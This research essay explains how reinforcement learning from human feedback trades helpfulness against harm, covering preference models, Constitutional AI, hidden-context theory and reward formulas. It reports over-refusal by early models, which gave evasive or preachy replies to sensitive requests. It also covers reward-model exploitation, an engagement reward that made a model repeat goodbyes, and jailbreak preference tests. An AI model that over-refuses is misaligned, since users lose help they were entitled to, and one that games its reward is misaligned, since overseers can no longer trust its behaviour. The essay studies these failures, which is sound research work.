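# Training AI on principles that conflict: one blended reward, a harm limit, or an adjustable balance

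## What must training decide when two sound principles collide?

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a program that continues text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid certain kinds of harm. Developers usually write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its "model spec" and Anthropic does in its "constitution". Nearly all of these documents include the principles that the model should be helpful to the person asking and that it should avoid causing harm.

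Hardly anyone objects to the principles that a model should be helpful and that it should avoid harm. Most of the time one answer satisfies both, as when a model clearly explains compound interest. On some requests, though, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful one, and the model still has to respond. Its response implies a rate at which it gives up helpfulness to reduce harm, and training sets that rate whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

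### Contradiction and conflict

Suppose a developer trains a model always to reply in one sentence and also always to reply in at least three. These rules contradict each other, because no reply to any prompt can satisfy both. The developer can fix this only by dropping or rewriting one of them.

"Be helpful" and "avoid harm" conflict only on some prompts. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg can get an answer that satisfies both. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example, in which a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An accurate reply lists possible causes, including frightening ones. A calming reply leaves out the frightening ones, and a cautious reply sends the user to a doctor. Accuracy, reassurance and referral to experts are all reasonable aims that are compatible on most prompts but call for different replies here,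 which makes this a conflict in application.

In 1980, the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if "there are possible circumstances in which no conflict will emerge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Dilemmas* quotes this definition and shows its limits with an example. A defence attorney must keep a client's confidences and must also be candid with the court. These rules are consistent because she could always follow both in a world where clients never commit perjury, but that doesn't help her when a client lies under oath.

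Training must decide how much harm to accept for how much help, and ranking the principles does not settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an objection to such rankings that goes back to W. D. Ross: preventing harm often outranks keeping a promise, but preventing a mild harm does not outrank keeping a very important promise. Similarly, a chatbot that always put avoiding harm first would refuse any request with a conceivable risk, including most questions about medicines, ladders and kitchen knives, while one that always put helpfulness first would provide anything it was asked for.

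Buyl and colleagues measured how often principles conflict, using a list of 21 principles and two public datasets of paired answers built for safety training. For each principle separately, they had GPT-4o judge which answer in a pair fitted it better. In 15 to 20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured an answer favoured the same one, or none favoured either. The share is a rough estimate, because it relies on one model's judgement and depends on the list, since adding principles tends to add conflicts.

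In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests, each designed to make two legitimate values conflict. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve leading models of the time diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own spec. All five broke the spec in 0.7% of the cases where they gave similar answers and in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers each break some rule, the most likely explanation is that no answer could satisfy all the rules. Some of the effect may come from vague wording, because the three models used as judges agreed with one another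 only about 70% of the time.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely settle by themselves how they apply to a particular case. When they conflict or give no clear answer, somebody or something has to supply the missing judgement. Razeghi says it can enter through the instructions to annotators, the rules for breaking ties, the way developers aggregate the labels, or some later stage of training. This is more defensible than the claim in *The Specification Trap* (2025) that a constitution listing helpfulness and harmlessness names a conflict without resolving it, so training has to supply a hidden weighting. That claim is too strong for the current OpenAI and Anthropic documents, which include strategies for resolving conflicts, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out. Anthropic's also openly discusses when fixed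 rules work better than judgement.

### How a principle becomes a number

The standard way to train a model to follow a principle is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. The developer first trains a model to follow instructions, then collects people's preferences between answers and trains a second model to predict them, and finally adjusts the first model so that the second model gives its answers high scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes, for example, training on mathematics problems with checkable answers. It remains the main tool for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

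Training starts from comparisons between pairs of answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to chat with Anthropic's early models. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful one in some conversations and the more harmful one in others. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In later methods a language model often makes the comparison, with a written principle in its prompt, but each comparison still consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking one answer as worse.

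A preference model turns these marks into scores. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, $r$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and is a close relative of chess ratings. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. During training, the preference model assigns a score to each answer in a pair, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the annotator picked. The loss is 0.13 if the picked answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores shift until the gaps between them roughly match how often people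 preferred one sort of answer to another.

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Adding five points to every answer's score changes none of them, so the scores from this procedure can be used to rank two answers to a question but can't be used to judge whether either is acceptable. A developer needs extra labels to make zero meaningful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) also asked annotators to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. They used these labels to train a separate cost model, which scores harm and sets the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero.

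A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice. An annotator who prefers a cautious answer to a thorough one may have found it less dangerous or just clearer, but the mark is the same. If the annotator weighed danger against usefulness, the score records only the result. Buyl and colleagues see this as a basic weakness of training on comparisons.

Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to work. The model under training is called the policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. The policy writes an answer, the preference model (now usually called a reward model) scores it, and the training program changes the policy's parameters a little, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone, this process can go wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason: the reward model contains errors,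 and a policy that maximises its score may end up exploiting them. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and is zero when the two are identical. The developer picks $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how much training can raise the score.

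Bai and colleagues measured this danger by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and used the other to score it independently. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. Their drift penalty did little to prevent this. With $\beta$ at 0.001 and a divergence typically below 100, it subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.1 raises the probability that one response is preferred from 50% to only 52.5%. They suspected the penalty was unnecessary.

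The balance between helpfulness and harm has to come from $r$, not from $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ preserves more of the starting model's behaviour, whatever that is, so if the starting model refuses too much, a large $\beta$ helps to preserve the refusals. Since the policy can maximise only one number at a time, the two principles must be combined into one number at some point.

### Three answers to one request

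An invented case makes the choice concrete. Someone writes that they have lost the key to their front door and asks how to pick the lock. The story is probably true, but a burglar could tell it too. The model might give any of three answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full: step-by-step instructions for picking the lock | 10 | +4 |
| Partial: how such locks work in general, and how to get a locksmith or landlord to open the door | 6 | −1 |
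| Refusal: a polite no | 1 | −3 |

Harm above 0 counts as unsafe, so only the full answer is over the line.

The table's middle row matters more than it may seem to. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained earlier models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound under one phrasing and refused under another, although both prompts asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI trained three kinds of response that closely match the table: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives.

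On a plot with harm on the horizontal axis and helpfulness on the vertical, the refusal is at the lower left. The partial answer is well above it and a little to the right, where harm is still below zero and therefore safe. The full answer is at the upper right, where harm is above zero and therefore unsafe. Moving from the refusal to the partial answer adds 5 points of helpfulness and 2 of harm. Moving from there to the full answer adds only 4 more points of helpfulness, but 5 more of harm.

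None of the three answers beats another on both helpfulness and harm. A fourth answer, a vague lecture that names the tools and explains nothing, might score 4 on helpfulness and +1 on harm. The partial answer is better on both, so there is never a reason to prefer the lecture. Removing every option of that kind leaves the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

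The definition uses policies rather than single answers because a model can vary its response. A model that chose between the full answer and the refusal by coin toss would average 5.5 on helpfulness and +0.5 on harm, which is worse on both scores than always giving the partial answer. But if a model mixes the partial answer with either the full answer or the refusal, no other policy can improve one score without worsening the other. The front on the plot is therefore two straight lines that meet at the partial answer, with the steeper one on the left.

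For real models nobody knows the front in advance, so researchers estimate it by training repeatedly with different balances. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) does this for models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families at five settings, with weights from 0.2 to 0.8. Bai and colleagues documented the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, and *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) still finds it. But plenty of bad behaviour lies off the front. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a set of tests that keeps the task fixed and varies the user's apparent purpose, found models that changed their response after a small rewording or gave answers that were abstract but still unsafe. Better training can fix such failures without sacrificing either principle. Once a policy is on the front, improving it on one principle makes it worse on the other,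 and the shape of the front doesn't determine which point a developer should pick.

### Four ways to settle it

Developers and researchers have tried four main designs.

- **A blended preference model.** The developer trains one preference model on both kinds of judgement, and the share of each kind in the data shapes the balance.
- **A fixed formula.** The developer keeps a score for each quality and joins the two by a rule, such as the weighted sum in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) or the product of helpfulness and safety that Yuan and colleagues used for GPT-5.
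- **A harm limit.** Training makes the policy as helpful as it can while holding its average harm score under a ceiling, which is the approach of Dai and colleagues.
- **An adjustable balance.** Training produces a model whose balance can still move afterwards, as in *Beyond Compromise* (2026), where answers grow more detailed as the weight on helpfulness rises.

In each design, a data share, trade-off weight, harm limit or mixing coefficient determines where on the front the model ends up. We can ask of each design who chooses this setting and when.

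## What does a single blended preference model do with the conflict?

A blended preference model balances helpfulness against harm without an explicit rule for how much harm to accept in return for more help. The balance depends largely on the proportions of helpfulness and harm judgements in the data, which the developer sets before training the preference model. Anyone who wants a different balance later has to change the data, retrain the preference model and then retrain the policy.

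### Two sets of comparisons, one score

Bai and colleagues built the best-known model of this kind from their two sets of comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harm. For the second set, workers did red-teaming, which means they tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery. The researchers never instructed workers to weigh helpfulness against harm. They pooled the two sets and trained one preference model to score the better answer in each pair higher, where "better" meant more helpful in one set and less harmful in the other.

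The first round of collection produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones. Later rounds, with improved models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 red-teaming ones, so the full collection had nearly three times as many helpfulness comparisons as red-teaming ones. The imbalance looks like a by-product of how the project ran, not a decision about how much harm to accept.

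Workers could also say how strongly they preferred an answer. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so a modest preference for a clearer recipe counted as much as a strong objection to instructions for a weapon.

OpenAI used a different design for GPT-5, but Anthropic's public dataset is still popular. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, by Eshaan Tanwar and Pepa Atanasova, reports that in October 2026 the dataset had over 28,000 downloads a month and that developers had used it to train more than 500 public reward models.

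### What happens when the mixture changes

Bai and colleagues tested how much the proportion of each kind of data matters by training preference models on mixtures that ran from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so only the proportions differed. They trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and tested each on unseen comparisons of both kinds.

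Models trained on only one quality did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would get about 50% of the red-teaming pairs right, the same as random guessing. A score far below that means the model tends to score the more harmful answer higher. A model trained only on helpfulness gives high scores to answers that do what the user asked, and in a red-teaming conversation those are usually the harmful ones. A model trained only on harmlessness gives high scores to answers that hold back, which are usually the less helpful ones.

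Models trained on a mixture could do well on both tests, and the proportions mattered less for larger models. For small models, average accuracy across the two tests peaked somewhere in the middle. For large models, it was nearly flat across most proportions and dropped steeply only near the two ends.

The researchers also tried leaving the data alone and changing how much each kind of error counted in training:

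$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is a weight the developer picks. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one.

This suggests that learning one principle need not damage the other. But a developer who wants to adjust the balance may get little from changing the loss weight, since a tenfold change barely moved the large model's accuracy. Both tests use pairs from the same two sets of conversations, so a model can do well by recognising which set a prompt came from and applying the matching standard. It could therefore score highly on both tests and still have no sensible way to judge responses to a request that belongs to neither set, such as the lock-picking one.

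### Why the early models refused too much

The trained policies had a more visible problem. Bai and colleagues found that earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they might recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. This is a form of over-refusal, and the researchers concluded that training had pushed the policies too far toward harmlessness and not far enough toward helpfulness.

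They supported this by scoring a policy's answers to the two kinds of prompt separately throughout training. Scores on red-teaming prompts climbed to the top of the range in the comparison data, while scores on helpfulness prompts stayed within the ordinary range, with room to improve. The researchers' explanation is that a policy can score very well on harmlessness with something like "I can't answer that", which only requires recognising harmful requests. Helpfulness takes more skill, so training improves it more slowly.

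The red-teaming labels made this worse. Workers marked the *more harmful* of two answers, and the conversation then continued from that answer. The data therefore contained plenty of information about what to avoid but very little about how to respond well to a harmful request, especially after the first turn. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", as they called it, a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, but this labeling method seldom rewarded such replies.

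In the lock-picking example, a worker never marks against the refusal. If the worker compares it with the full instructions, they mark against the instructions. If they compare it with the partial answer, any mark goes against the partial answer because it is slightly more harmful.

The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. This fraction became another setting to adjust, along with the share of comparisons and the loss weight. For the longer term, they recommended asking workers to choose the best answer instead of the worst, although workers in early trials had found this confusing because they had to provoke bad behaviour while rewarding good behaviour.

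*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), published eight months later by much the same group, gave a second explanation. It attributed the evasiveness mainly to workers rewarding evasive answers, since nobody had told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an equally harmless evasion. It added that asking workers to mark the more harmful answer may also have contributed. Neither paper reports an experiment that separates the two explanations, and both may be right. On either account, much of the problem came from what the workers were asked. Changing only the data share would reduce refusals overall without teaching the model what to do instead.

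### Sixteen principles, drawn at random

*Constitutional AI* kept the blended preference model but replaced the human judgements of harm with a model's. For each red-teaming prompt, a model wrote two answers. A second model, the feedback model, then read the conversation, both answers and one written principle, and judged which answer fitted the principle better. One principle was to choose the less harmful answer, favouring what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities the feedback model gave the two answers became the label, so a label could be 70/30 instead of simply picking one answer.

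Bai and colleagues wrote 16 such principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained one preference model on the combined data. Harmlessness comparisons made up 57% of the total.

Each comparison uses one randomly drawn principle, so the process never decides which principle should give way when two conflict. Suppose that on requests like the lock-picking one, ten of the principles favour the partial answer and six favour the refusal, all with complete confidence. Over many similar prompts, 62.5% of the labels favour the partial answer, and the preference model learns to score it about half a point higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring answer. The six principles that favour refusal narrow the gap, but they may have no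 effect on the answer the user sees.

This means each principle on the list counts once, so an idea counts twice if a developer writes it down twice in slightly different words, which could easily happen by accident. The researchers also used 16 principles in an earlier stage of training, where a model criticised and rewrote its own answers, and they described many of those as quite similar.

*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* reports an advantage from averaging. Drawing from 16 principles gave a noticeably more robust preference model than using one principle for every label. To soften the model's tone, the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy or overreactive answers, without giving any principle priority. This moved part of the trade-off into the wording of the principles.

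Another technical choice probably affected the balance. In some runs the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, which pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on these labels became more extreme, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% label corresponds to a lead of only 0.4 points. The human helpfulness labels had no such limit, so the change presumably gave harmlessness less weight, although the paper presents it only as a way to make training more stable.

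The resulting models were less harmful than the earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness, and almost never evasive. The workers who compared them now had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured the new models. With too much training, the new models also developed a stock response to people who made harmful requests, either treating them harshly or telling them that they were valued and cared for.

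### What a score fitted to mixed judgements measures

In theory, we can say exactly what a preference model learns from annotators who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the preference model's input. An annotator's income or mood can be hidden context. So can the question the annotator was answering, if the developer mixes helpfulness and harm judgements without labelling them.

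They proved that a score fitted to such data ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival that a voter places below them. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer, taken over all the judges. The reason is fairly simple. When the Bradley-Terry loss is as low as it can go, the scores satisfy this equation for every answer $a$:

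$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(c))}} = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

The right-hand side adds up how often $a$ really beats each rival $c$. The left-hand side adds up how often the scores predict that it will. Fitting makes the two totals equal. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher real one, and the order of the scores is the order of the Borda counts. (The proof also covers a version with a small penalty on large scores.)

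Consider the three answers to the lock-picking request. Judges of helpfulness rank them full, partial, refusal. Judges of harm rank them refusal, partial, full. Let $h$ be the share of comparisons that helpfulness judges make, and suppose that judges never waver:

- The full answer beats both rivals whenever a helpfulness judge decides, so its average is $h$.
- The refusal beats both rivals whenever a harm judge decides, so its average is $1-h$.
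- The partial answer beats the refusal with helpfulness judges and the full answer with harm judges. Its average is $(h + 1 - h)/2$, which is always one half.

The full answer scores highest when $h$ is above 50%, and the refusal scores highest when it is below 50%. At exactly 50%, all three tie. The partial answer, which many people would consider the sensible compromise, never scores highest on its own. Moving the data share from 49% to 51% switches the top-scoring answer from the refusal to the full answer.

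Real judges do waver, and this can rescue the compromise. Suppose the helpfulness and harm figures given earlier for these answers work as Bradley-Terry scores. The full answer then leads the partial one by four points on helpfulness and trails it by five on harm. The refusal leads the partial answer by only two points on harm, so harm judges prefer the refusal 88% of the time instead of always. The average win rates become:

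| Judges | Helpfulness share | Full | Partial | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never waver | 40% | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.60** |
| Never waver | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Never waver | 60% | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Graded | 40% | 0.40 | 0.54 | **0.57** |
| Graded | 50% | 0.50 | **0.53** | 0.47 |
| Graded | 60% | **0.60** | 0.53 | 0.38 |

With graded judgements, the partial answer wins when the helpfulness share is between about 43% and 53%. Harm judges see little difference between it and a refusal, so some of them vote for it. If every point counted a quarter as much, making judges less sure of every choice, the range would widen to about 31% to 57%. Whether the partial answer wins therefore depends on how consistent the annotators are, which has nothing to do with whether it is the right answer.

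Which answer wins also depends on which other answers are in the data. The vague lecture is worse than the partial answer on both scores. If it is added to the earlier case, where judges never waver, every judge gives the partial answer an extra win. The partial answer's average rises from one half to two thirds, while the averages of the full answer and the refusal stay at $h$ and $1-h$. The partial answer now wins whenever the helpfulness share is between one third and two thirds. Adding an answer that nobody should choose has changed which of the others wins. In practice, the answers in the data depend on which models wrote them.

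Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their views. Suppose 60% of the judges care about helpfulness, so the full answer beats the partial answer by 0.60 to 0.50. If the harm judges all pretend to prefer the partial answer to the refusal, the partial answer's average rises to 0.70 and it wins, which they like better than a win for the full answer.

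A more basic problem is that comparisons don't show how much better one answer is than another. The paper proves that no method can always recover an answer's average value from them, even with unlimited data. In its example, one answer is always worth 0. The other is worth 3 to half the judges and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1, but each answer would still win half the comparisons, so the data would be the same even though the better answer had changed. For helpfulness and harm, this means that a better algorithm can't find the trade-off weight in the comparisons, so somebody has to supply it.

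An even split can come from a single person too. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people whose priorities conflict. Someone may have no firm answer when choosing between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers, because their priorities conflict, or between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag, because they don't care about either. If they have to pick, their choices may look equally random in both cases, and a Bradley-Terry model treats both the conflict and the indifference as noise. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people report that they are undecided, which often reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences in simulations. Those simulations used simple decisions with known features, so it is unclear whether this would work as well for chatbot answers.

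The Borda theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that each answer's score can take any value, independent of the others. Real training doesn't meet these conditions. A neural network is trained on limited data and gives similar answers similar scores. I would treat the percentages above as an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast for any model.

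### The conflict inside small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the conflict inside the preference models. They took six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and trained each one on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, on the harmlessness part, and on both. They ran each combination three times, which produced 54 reward models.

The models trained on only one quality gave extreme results. On dangerous requests that a model should refuse, the helpfulness-only models scored the refusal higher 0.2% of the time, and the harmlessness-only models did so 96% of the time. On safe requests that merely contain alarming words, the helpfulness-only models scored a proper answer higher 91% of the time, and the harmlessness-only models did so 6% of the time.

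To measure how much mixing hurts performance, the researchers took the test items that at least one of the two specialists got right and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right. They call this share *retention*. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tests and 0.62 on harmlessness tests. It was above 0.9 on some easy instruction-following tests and about 0.25 on several tests built around answers that look helpful but miss the point.

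Those averages make mixing look worse than it is. A model that always prefers refusals and a model that never does will, between them, get every question about refusing right, but neither can tell a safe request from a dangerous one. On XSTest, a test set that includes both kinds of request, the mixed models were somewhat less accurate than the better specialist on each kind but much more accurate overall. They were right on 86% of the requests they should refuse and 64% of those they should answer, an average of 75%, while each type of specialist averaged about 52%.

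The researchers also examined individual neurons, the small units that carry out a network's calculations. They selected the most active tenth for helpfulness and the most active tenth for harmlessness. About half of the combined set was common to both, compared with 30% for a random selection with the same number in each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one quality lowered accuracy by about one point at most.

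They then copied the shared neurons' activity into the mixed model, once from the helpfulness-only model and once from the harmlessness-only model. On harmlessness tests, the two transplants tended to push accuracy in opposite directions. The agreement score between them, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. This supports the idea that the two qualities compete for the same parts of the network. On helpfulness tests, the scores were −0.04 for the shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones, a difference too small to support much.

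All of these models are tiny by current standards, with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Within the SmolLM2 family, the accuracy lost by mixing shrank quickly as the models got larger. On unseen comparisons from Anthropic's data, the mixed model was about 6 points less accurate than the specialists at 135 million parameters and about 1 point less at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no clear trend.

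### Can a larger model tell the two kinds of prompt apart?

Bai and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a blended preference model may first identify the kind of conversation and then score the answers accordingly. On that account, larger models would be less sensitive to the mixture because they better distinguish reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, the context isn't really hidden, and the Borda result applies much less.

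The best evidence for this comes from an appendix to the paper on hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained preference models, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on Anthropic's original labels. Most helpfulness prompts were innocent and most red-teaming prompts were plainly designed to cause trouble, so the models could identify the type of prompt and apply the right standard. To hide that context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer revealed which standard applied.

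The researchers tested the resulting models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. The helpfulness-only model preferred the harmful answer in 52% of pairs, the harmlessness-only model in 4%, and the combined model in 25%. At judging helpfulness, the harmlessness-only model was about as accurate as guessing, at 49.5%, while the combined model reached 68%. The researchers conclude that blending two objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. That is plausible, but the 25% comes from data they had altered to make the conflict worse, so it doesn't show how often a model trained on the original labels would fail.

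Sorting prompts works only when the prompt shows which standard should apply. A question about boiling eggs and a request for help with a bank robbery both do this. The lock-picking request doesn't, because an honest tenant and a burglar could send the same words, and even a larger model couldn't tell from the prompt which of them had written it. For such requests, the score still depends on which annotators happened to see similar prompts and what question they were answering. Jailbreaks deliberately create the same uncertainty by making a harmful request look like an ordinary one.

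Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the preference model give a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. The range tends to be wide where helpfulness and harm judgements conflict. A developer can then rank answers by the bottom of their range, which penalises those that some judges would strongly reject. In one version, this cut the share of jailbreak pairs in which the model preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, two points below that of the ordinary combined model. The developer can change how low in the range to rank answers without retraining the preference model, though the policy would still need new training. The researchers note that a developer could instead train separate models for helpfulness and harm and combine their scores explicitly, provided somebody has recorded which question each annotator was answering.

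## What changes when separate scores are joined by a fixed formula?

With separate scores for helpfulness and safety, a developer can tell a useful but dangerous answer from a safe but useless one. A blended preference model may give both the same score. But training still maximises a single scalar reward, so the developer has to combine the two scores with a formula, which now determines much of the trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

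A formula is easier to inspect than a data share because the developer can calculate which answer it favours. The developer can also change the formula without collecting new comparisons, but must retrain the policy each time.

### Four answers under three formulas

Suppose the model could give the person who has lost their door key a fourth, borderline answer, which explains how to pick a simple household lock but leaves out anything about better locks. It solves the person's problem completely, but reasonable people would disagree about whether it is safe. The table gives each answer invented scores for helpfulness and safety from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and shows the reward it would earn under three formulas.

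| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal sum | Product | Switch, ordinary prompt | Switch, safety-tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline | 1.0 | 0.5 | **1.50** | 0.50 | **1.00** | 0.50 |
| Partial | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.45 | **0.51** | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **1.00** |

The equal sum adds the two scores and the product multiplies them. The switch, which Meta used in 2023 to train its Llama 2 chat models, uses only the safety score if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below a cut-off of 0.15. Otherwise it uses only the helpfulness score.

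With the same scores, the borderline answer wins under the sum, the partial answer under the product, and either the borderline answer or the refusal under the switch, depending on the tag. Two of these wins are narrow. The borderline answer would also win under the product if its safety score were 0.52 instead of 0.50.

The formulas disagree because they price safety differently. Write $h$ for helpfulness and $s$ for safety. In a weighted sum, the price is the trade-off weight $\lambda$:

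$$r = h + \lambda s$$

For any answer, a gain of 0.1 in safety makes up for a loss of $0.1\lambda$ in helpfulness. Among these four answers, the borderline one scores highest when $\lambda$ is below about 1.14, the partial one between 1.14 and 2.67, and the refusal above that. The full answer never scores highest at any positive weight because the borderline answer is safer and just as helpful. Some reasonable compromises can also fail to score highest at any weight.

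In a product, $r = h \cdot s$, the price changes from one answer to the next. For small changes in the scores, the reward changes by

$$\Delta r \approx s\,\Delta h + h\,\Delta s$$

so one unit of safety is worth $h/s$ units of helpfulness. That comes to 2.0 for the borderline answer, about 0.7 for the partial answer and 0.2 for the refusal. Making the borderline answer safer by 0.01 is worth giving up 0.02 of its helpfulness. For the refusal, a gain of only 0.002 in helpfulness makes up for losing 0.01 of safety. A product therefore pushes hard for more safety when an answer is very helpful but doubtful, and pushes refusals to become more useful.

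The switch has the most abrupt trade-offs between safety and helpfulness. Extra helpfulness doesn't raise the reward on tagged prompts, and on ordinary prompts extra safety stops raising it once an answer clears the cut-off.

Sums and products also respond differently when scores are rescaled or shifted. Doubling every safety score doubles the influence of safety in a sum, but doesn't change which answer wins under a product. Adding 0.1 to every safety score doesn't change the ranking under a sum, but under the product it makes the borderline answer win, by 0.60 to 0.57. A product therefore needs scores with a meaningful zero, which an ordinary preference model can't provide.

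### Weighted sums in practice

In a weighted sum, a score's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies between answers. Suppose a developer puts a weight of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on helpfulness, but safety scores differ by at most 1 point between answers while helpfulness scores differ by up to 10. Safety can change the reward by at most 0.7 points and helpfulness by up to 3, so helpfulness dominates despite its smaller weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, warns about this problem.

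Rescaling every score to the same spread, the obvious remedy, did poorly in the same work's experiments with a search agent, because being correct then counted no more than a minor quality such as avoiding redundancy. Simply adding the scores also failed, because the agent collected the minor rewards while its accuracy fell. The version that worked gave the minor rewards only when the answer was correct. The result carries over only loosely to chatbots, which often lack the right answers a search agent can be checked against, but it favours formulas in which failing at one thing cancels the reward for another.

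In a Meta experiment described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with reward weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They then added a reward for the predicted chance that a user would react to the answer with a heart emoji. Each reward applied only to its own set of prompts, so the weights controlled how much each kind of training counted. They didn't directly set how much helpfulness could make up for a loss of safety within a single answer.

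The researchers left the first two weights alone and raised the third. At a weight of 0.1, heart reactions in a live test rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. At 0.3, reactions rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. Safety also got worse, by a similar amount at both weights. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, apparently because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. In the worst examples, the model said goodbye turn after turn. Leaving a weight unchanged doesn't protect the quality it applies to. Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted mixture with a constraint, so that training optimizes for heart reactions only while helpfulness stays high.

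### Llama 2's switch

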